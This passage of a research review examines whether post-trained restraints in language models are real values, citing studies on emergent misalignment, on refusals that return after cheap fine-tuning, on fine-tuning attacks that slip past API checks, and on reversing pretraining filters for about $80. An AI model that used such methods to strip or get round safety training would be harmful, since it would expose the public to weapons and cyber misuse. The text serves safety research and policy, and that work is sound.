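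The 30% figure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the examples fit a taste for formality as well as they fit a moral principle. The models also stayed below 50% when the researchers explicitly told them to go by the deeper value, which is stronger evidence. Still, the models were predicting someone else's choices from examples in a prompt, and their own weights never changed. The experiment's design is more useful here than its result. When features always occur together, nobody can tell which of them a model learned, so the test has to separate them.

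### Persistence under harmless training

Li and colleagues released two versions of Qwen3-32B trained to avoid misconduct as agents, one by demonstrations alone and the other by midtraining followed by demonstrations. To test whether the effect of this training lasted, De la Fuente and Conmy trained each version further on generic, harmless instructions and tracked how far misconduct returned toward the original model's level.

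At its worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88% of its improvement, while the midtrained model had lost 39%. If the original training had cut misconduct from 50% to 10%, these losses would raise it back to about 45% and 26%. The researchers ran each test only once and treat the result as directional. It is consistent with the idea that a restraint taught with its reasons lasts longer, though even the midtrained model lost more than a third of its improvement.

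The harmless data may also not have been neutral, even though its topics were. Claude wrote the alignment demonstrations, but the harmless examples contained Qwen's own reasoning. If the original Qwen3-32B generated them, as it did for a related experiment in the same paper, the further training partly taught the model to write as it had before the alignment training. Scores on difficult science questions, which the Claude-written data had lowered, recovered during the further training. The model may therefore have lost some of its restraint because it returned to its old style of reasoning, rather than through general forgetting.

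*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 60,000 educational chemistry texts for the later training. Scores on two tests of value alignment fell in every model, but the models trained on persona data from the start of pretraining kept their lead. The attack success rate on a jailbreak test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early persona data offered no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training kept the rate at about 2%. A model can evidently keep much of its score on value tests while losing most of its refusals.

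### Persistence through reinforcement learning

The effect of later training depends heavily on what it rewards. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the benefit of training on constitutional documents persisted through RL, and RL improved alignment further. But that RL targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a harder test. The researchers trained copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents in which AIs behave either well or badly. They then gave all the copies reasoning training on math, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

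On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. On more realistic chats, the two kinds of document gave similar scores in most cases, and both did at least as well as using no documents. On agent tasks, the average differences were not significant. The researchers suggest that either kind of document may simply make alignment more salient to a model. That would mean the copies had learned something from the documents, but not the characters' values.

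These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the documents, the RL and the models all differed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also describes the evidence on midtraining as mixed. For now, a claim that an effect "survives RL" is incomplete unless it specifies which RL was used.

Values can also come from RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's RL data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of ordinary RL, using 53 evaluations that did not resemble the training data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the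 improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

Two further comparisons make this good evidence of generalization. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including one that tests for cheating on impossible coding problems. When the researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the gains on a representative set of evaluations disappeared, which shows that exposure to the topics wasn't enough without the original rewards.

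To test persistence, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the models' scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Loss before any RL | Loss after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

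The trait-trained model still learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. Unfortunately, the comparison model here had not been through RL at all. A lot of RL of any kind might make a model harder to disturb, as the researchers acknowledge. The model with equal ordinary RL would have been the right control, and they had already used one in their other experiments. (*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes this fine-tuning comparison as compute-matched, which it was not.)

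A test with harmful prompts did include the matched control. When a prompt told the models to act as a careless medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful advice helped both models about equally. The trait-trained model's resistance was therefore selective, which looks more like a value than resistance to all prompts would. However, a model could resist instructions in this way and still give way to retraining.

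### Does an easy return rule out a value?

A behavior's return after a little training shows that the restraint on it was never a value only if values resist such training. Research on emergent misalignment makes that premise hard to accept.

Emergent misalignment is the effect He and colleagues used to build one of their model organisms. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as recommending violence and praising Nazi ideology, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

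Training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, did not have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the examples makes the difference. The model seems to have generalized from the examples to the sort of character who would slip security flaws into a stranger's program.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that fits this account. In pretraining text, the pattern is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code returned to 0% misalignment after training on only 120 examples of secure code.

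The easy return of a behavior doesn't prove that a model never had a value against it. Training on 6,000 coding examples disturbed GPT-4o's good conduct, and 120 examples removed the misconduct that replaced it, even though that misconduct covered many subjects. If a real value or disposition couldn't be undone so easily, the model would have had no values, good or bad, at any point, and the word "value" would no longer distinguish one kind of conduct from another. We don't apply this standard to people. Someone who becomes dishonest after a year in a corrupt office may well have been honest before.

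Training on insecure code evidently did more than uncover what was already there. Like GPT-4o, a base model became misaligned after training on insecure code, but it did not after training on secure code. A defender of the argument could say that GPT-4o's good conduct was a thin layer that fine-tuning removed, but this would not explain the base model's misalignment, because a base model has no such layer.

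If a restrained behavior returns easily, that is weak evidence that the restraint was a copied pattern. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that some course of training removes 90% of copied patterns and 60% of values. Seeing a restraint disappear then multiplies the odds that it was a copied pattern by only 1.5, while seeing one survive multiplies the odds that it was a value by 4. So if values are often fragile too, survival is the more informative result. But a restraint can also survive for other reasons. PEARL made a restraint on cheating last, though no one had shown that the restraint was a value.

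### If values are only stable dispositions

One reply is that a model's value can only be a stable disposition, so a restraint that a hundred examples can remove isn't a value.

I think the reply is roughly right to define a value by its stability across situations. But stability across training is a separate property, so it doesn't follow that a model never had a value if further training can remove it. A disposition concerns what something would do in various circumstances as it is now. A wine glass is fragile even though a manufacturer could have toughened it, and toughening it would not show that it had never been fragile. Likewise, a model with fixed weights may avoid deception across thousands of unfamiliar situations, even if further training would change the weights and perhaps the disposition.

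Researchers who study values in models mostly rely on stability across situations. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) adopt the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action and are most apparent under challenge. They therefore test models on scenarios where two values would lead to different actions. These scenarios challenge the model's values without changing its weights.

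Some models may fail even this requirement. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, when asked each question five times, were consistent on math but gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions in a subjective task, which was to predict the emoji that goes with a tweet. However, several emojis can suit the same tweet, so a person with firm principles might also pick a different one each time.

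A stricter view would require a model to endorse a value on reflection, not just be disposed to act on it. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people want from what they want to want. The closest a model comes to such endorsement is what it writes about its own principles, and that is poor evidence. Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the traits from their training well before they reliably acted on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

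Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on other values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would shift the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activity when applying each value was a better predictor (0.45). So a developer who trains a model on "honesty" should not assume that the model has learned what people mean by the word.

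The dispositional view therefore holds up fairly well, provided it requires the right dispositions. A value has to carry over to unfamiliar cases, but only to those where the reasons for it still apply. The boxing habit meets the first condition but not the second. How long a disposition lasts under training matters for other reasons, especially to anyone who plans to retrain the model.

### Which stage the values come from

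If a model's values closely follow those of whoever wrote its demonstrations, that is some reason to suspect copying. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on 550 questions about contested topics at many points during post-training. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of supervised fine-tuning. Training the same model on Alpaca instead raised that probability by 1 point and the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points.

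Preference training usually changed less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns the values SFT has set. They plausibly attribute this to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected responses express nearly the same values. When they built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference training did change the model's stances. But even with a standard dataset, one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

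Results from other models are similarly mixed. Google DeepMind's comparison pointed to SFT for Gemini, but in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels report that safety-related values in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter assistant rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They also used the model's internal activity to predict the changes from the preference data before training, with a rank correlation of 0.741. The fall during DPO fits the rise in harmful help that Latif and colleagues measured after Olmo 3's preference training.

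However, a value learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) isn't necessarily a copied pattern. The advice data that worked so well on Claude was also SFT data. Llama took on WildChat's neutrality so quickly that it does look like imitation. But the test would have to distinguish a balanced view of immigration from a habit of avoiding the question, and a "neutral" label covers both.

### How refusals distort the measurements

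WildChat's answers came largely from GPT-3.5, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as prone to neutral, refusal-like replies. Refusals cause the same problem in many tests of values. If a model scores best on respect for copyright by declining to copy a book, and best on concern for safety by declining to explain a weapon, then a model that refuses more will appear to hold both values more strongly, even if it has learned only to refuse.

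Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether refusals explained their trait-trained model's better results. That model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When they compared only the cases in which both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. This comparison leaves out the requests that the trait-trained model refused, which may have been the hardest, but it shows that refusals can't account for the whole gain.

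Emergent misalignment shows more clearly that refusal is separate from values. After training on insecure code, Betley and colleagues' models mostly kept refusing explicitly harmful requests but gave malicious advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but showed no comparable misconduct elsewhere. An evaluator who measured only refusals would have ranked the insecure-code models as safer, even though they behaved worse elsewhere.

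In agents, a lost skill can also look like restraint. Some of Google DeepMind's training data had no tool calls, and models trained on it sometimes became worse at using tools. A model that can't carry out a harmful action will score well on a test where the right choice is not to take it, and the model may make up a reason for holding back. Retraining such a model on ordinary tool use could bring the harmful action back without eroding any value, because the model never had a value against it.

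Discarding refusals helps with some of this, but a more direct approach is to include situations where the value calls for action. If a parent writes that a child has swallowed a cleaning product, a model disposed to protect people should give clear and correct first aid instructions, while one that has only learned to avoid the topic of dangerous substances will decline.

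## Whether post-training can serve as a safety barrier

A restraint doesn't have to be a value to be useful. If a company trains a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, what matters for safety is whether someone who wants that help can still get it. The ease with which suppressed behaviors return suggests a general argument against relying on post-training for this:

1. The suppressed behavior remains within the model's reach.
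2. Someone can train the model further.
3. Bringing the behavior back takes little training.
4. Nothing else stands in the way.

Therefore, post-training does not bar the behavior.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are only true in some cases. Whether the behavior is within reach depends on the model and the behavior. Whether someone can retrain the model, and whether anything else stands in the way, depends on the person, so the argument can be sound for one user of a model and unsound for another. Someone who has downloaded the weights can change them and skip the company's screening, while someone typing into a chat window can't change the weights and may have their messages screened.

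### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Post-training usually leaves abilities in place, but a developer can try to keep a model from learning them during pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

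The researchers then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the missing subjects. The filtered models showed substantial resistance even at this scale, whereas post-training safeguards typically fail within several hundred steps.

The filtered models come close to the control that most studies of suppressed behavior lack, because they had never learned the subject. They were much more resistant, which is good evidence that post-training leaves most such knowledge recoverable.

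It is less clear that filtering is a strong barrier in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run a few thousand more at little extra cost, so they expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 in computing.

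Maiwald and colleagues also measured such costs directly in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other models learn from text. They pretrained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins lowered performance on them, especially in the larger models, and hardly changed performance on other proteins. Retraining on the removed proteins recovered most or all of the lost performance. This took at most 20 hours of H100 time, or about $80. The full retraining run used 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pretraining.

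The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. Filtering that can be undone for $80 is a weak justification by itself, at least where the removed data are available.

How well a filter works also depends on whether it removes whole documents or individual tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical content as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they removed individual tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned so little medicine that an unfiltered model could have matched it with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was only about 1/30.

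They compared token filtering and document filtering with unlearning, a form of post-training that tries to erase knowledge the model already has. Recovering the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. A filter that misses a lot of relevant text may therefore protect a model only slightly better than unlearning does.

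Filtering by companies may have an even smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing, which suggests that much of the knowledge survived. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for its open-weight model gpt-oss, but in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that the model did about as well on biology as a comparable model trained without that reduction.

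It is also unclear whether filtering holds up better in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the retraining needed to undo filtering was a smaller fraction of pretraining for larger models, but in the protein models that fraction grew with model size.

### Putting knowledge in a removable part

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including people who develop vaccines. A company could pretrain separate models for trusted and untrusted users, but that would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM, which trains one model with removable parts.

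Next to the main processing block in each layer, GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer becomes

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E_core is the main block, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is on and every update changes it, but only some of the updates change the shared weights. Much of what the model learns specifically about virology therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it.

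Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. After they deleted the module for a subject, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model that had never trained on it. One GRAM training run replaced five runs on filtered data. When the researchers retrained the models on about 0.5 million tokens from a removed subject, a model that had been through unlearning recovered most of its knowledge of that subject, while the GRAM model resisted relearning about as well as a model trained on filtered data.

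GRAM removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. The filter let unlabeled virology text through, and the filtered models did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. The GRAM models did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. This may be because a module that already specializes in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled virology text.

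Resistance to retraining also improved as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, partly because the researchers retrained every model on the same 0.5 million tokens. If all the models kept the proportions of the 800-million-parameter one, that was about 20% of the virology text the smallest model would normally train on, but only 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues expect that more retraining would restore some of the knowledge, even in filtered models.

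The table compares the resistance to retraining in these studies.

| Study | Removed material | Largest model | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on biological threats | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens | 1.8 billion parameters | Until full recovery | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
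| Roland and colleagues | Sensitive subjects, held in modules | 5 billion parameters | 0.5 million tokens | About as resistant as filtering |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion parameters | 1.3 billion tokens | Most or all of the lost performance restored |

All of these models are small by current standards. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale. The company warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

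### What remains within reach

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models answered well. This matters for agents that can search the web. The researchers reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could read it without the model's help. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a task that combines many technical papers, which a capable model may do better than the person asking.

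A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* with invented drugs and effects. They treated saying what a given drug does as harmless, even if it causes heart failure, but telling someone which drug would cause heart failure as harmful. They removed every example of the harmful kind and pretrained a small model on the rest. Prompt attacks still got harmful answers 30.6% of the time, and the rate after harmless fine-tuning was 43.2%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

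Filtering seems even less suited to propensities, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models *less* robust to attacks after safety training. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find, whereas a propensity doesn't require precise knowledge and can emerge from almost anything. This hypothesis is plausible, since no filter could remove every text in which one person does what another asks, and it applies to much of the restraint that developers care about.

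For propensities, developers can add text to pretraining instead of removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on additional text about well-behaved AIs were better aligned after SFT and DPO than models that had only the post-training. Adding the text in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Li, Tang and their coauthors inserted short safety verdicts between pretraining passages, so that the model learned to check what it had just written. In the invented world of drugs, this cut the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and the model answered 75.0% of harmless questions correctly.

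The first premise therefore holds for most propensities and for any knowledge that a developer did not remove. Filtering can make the premise false for specific knowledge, but retraining on the right data can restore that knowledge.

### Is a little training always enough?

The behaviors covered so far usually came back after a hundred to a few thousand training examples, but some trained restraints lasted longer. PEARL made the suppression of a fault more durable, and the models that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on beneficial traits kept more of their good behavior when later trained on bad medical advice.

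These results matter most where nobody is trying to undo the restraint. Against a determined opponent, the methods have the same problem as filtering, because someone who can obtain 2,000 examples can often obtain 20,000. A safeguard that takes ten times as many examples to undo may prevent nearly all accidental damage but delay a deliberate attempt by only a few hours. None of the experiments tested PEARL or beneficial-trait training against an opponent who adapts to them.

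The size of the model could also matter. CTC at West Point, a research center on terrorism, says that removing refusals from frontier-scale models is uncertain and often damages the model. But Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused unsafe prompts at a rate near 0% and kept its general capabilities. Their result shows that the damage is avoidable, but they had OpenAI's own training software and expertise, so it doesn't show that an amateur could do the same.

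An amateur may not have to retrain a model to remove its restraint. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Once one skilled person has retrained a model and shared the result, everyone else can download it, however much training it took to remove the restraint.

### Testing the model an attacker could make

If refusals can disappear this easily, testing the released model reveals little about what a determined person could do with it. Developers can respond by removing the refusals themselves before release and measuring what the model can do without them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways malicious parties could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

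Wallace and colleagues carried out this assessment, assuming an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

Measuring what gpt-oss could do in biology required removing its refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained version beat the company's closed model o3 on one, by a single point, and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, and its safety group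 concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, and it failed mostly because it used time and tools poorly. The barrier was the model's lack of ability, which none of the fine-tuning recipes tested could overcome. That is a good barrier while it lasts, but it doesn't come from post-training, and developers work hard to remove it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of leading American models by July 2026.

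The OpenAI researchers acknowledge limits to their study. They did not put back the weapons-related documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, and their training sets were fairly small, so a well-funded attacker might get further. They also didn't fine-tune the other open models they used for comparison, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what other open models could already do. But they warn that a series of releases that each add only a little could still reach a dangerous level, so developers need to consider absolute risk as well.

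Public bodies have taken similar positions. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should use safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, in a passage quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, stresses that nobody can recall all copies of a model once its weights are public. Testing before release is therefore more important for open models, since a later patch would reach only the people who choose to install it.

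British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in the days before its planned open-weight release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, so an attacker might have had little restraint to remove. The agencies tested closed American models with their system-level safeguards off, which makes the comparison fair for capability but leaves out protections that users of those models would normally face.

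The release started a policy debate. Axios reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not sign. He opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and disputes the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards. The retraining results support his narrower point that safeguards are hard to keep on an open model. They don't show whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, which depends on much more than how well refusals survive retraining.

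### Four parties

Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much access a person has to the model and on what other protections remain.

| Party | Behavior within reach? | Can train the model? | Is little training enough? | Does nothing else stand in the way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of a hosted model | Usually | No | Does not arise | No: filters, monitoring, account checks |
| Customer who fine-tunes for harmless ends | Usually | Yes, through a service | Often, even by accident | No, if the provider tests the result and keeps its filters |
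| Holder of open or stolen weights | Unless the knowledge is missing | Yes | Usually | Mostly: only skill, data and computing costs |
| Developer in later training | Usually | Yes | Often, even by accident | No: tests and repairs before release |

The argument fails for the ordinary user, who can't train the model. Post-training still has to withstand clever prompts, and refusals that depend on the first few words of a reply withstand them poorly, but the provider's other protections help. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's flagship model that rarely refused the requests in one biology test when its outside filters were off. Variants with all the production safeguards refused every time. The filters evidently made up for a weakness in the model's own refusals.

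Providers can also change a hosted model's behavior after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed responses to 542 biology prompts for about a month. Most models stayed steady, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Providers can use such changes to correct mistakes, but a safety test from launch day may no longer describe the model people are using.

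A **customer with harmless ends** can accidentally erode a model's refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering the pretraining data protects against this particularly well. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general encyclopedia text, the models trained on filtered data did not regain the missing biology, while a post-training safeguard quickly stopped working. The provider can also add safety examples to the customer's data, test the fine-tuned model and keep screening its output.

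A provider of fine-tuning services can't always tell an honest customer from a dishonest one by checking their training data. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, found that harmful training could get past these services' checks even when the data looked harmless. The provider therefore also has to test what the model does after fine-tuning. The model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can withdraw it if it fails.

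The argument mostly succeeds for someone who holds the weights. They can retrain the model as often as they like and run it without filters or monitoring. The remaining barriers are what the model can't do, the cost of getting data to teach it those things, and the person's own lack of skill. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes AISI's view that cyber defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's leading abilities become available without the safeguards of closed models.

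Stolen weights raise the same problem, except that a company can try to prevent the theft. Modular pretraining helps less against theft than it does when a developer publishes a model. The developer can delete the virology module before publishing, but a thief who copies the full model from the company's servers gets that module too.

The **developer** wants the restraint but is also the party most likely to train the model again, and each new stage of training can undo what an earlier one taught. Something like this may have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused in the same test without filters. SecureBio does not give a cause, and a change in the safety data could also explain the difference. SecureBio reported early findings to OpenAI on October 30, 2026 and received updated versions on November 6. An updated variant refused every request in the test,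 even without the filters.

This quick repair shows why the argument is less worrying for developers than for holders of open weights. If a little training can undo a restraint, a little more can often restore it, provided someone notices that it is gone. The main difficulty for developers is noticing the loss. SecureBio found the fault because it had a test for that kind of request and ran it with the filters off. A test of the complete product would have shown nothing wrong, and nobody would have noticed a coverage gap in a situation they hadn't thought to test.

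### Combining post-training with other safeguards

Post-training can cover some of the weaknesses of filtering, even where it can't stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking prevented models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering alone did not do. Filtering resisted retraining that defeated circuit breaking. No combination resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information, so combining them is not enough for open weights. The combination looks much more effective for a hosted model, whose users can't retrain it.

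Refusal training can also work on a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. This wasn't obvious, since a model might need to understand a subject to recognize requests about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer general ones. The model trained on token-filtered data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions. The model trained on document-filtered data refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

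Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. This kind of restraint is crude. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could probably not train one to answer questions about neurology and refuse questions about infectious disease. A model that has learned both subjects can make that distinction, but then only its refusals keep the dangerous knowledge from the user.
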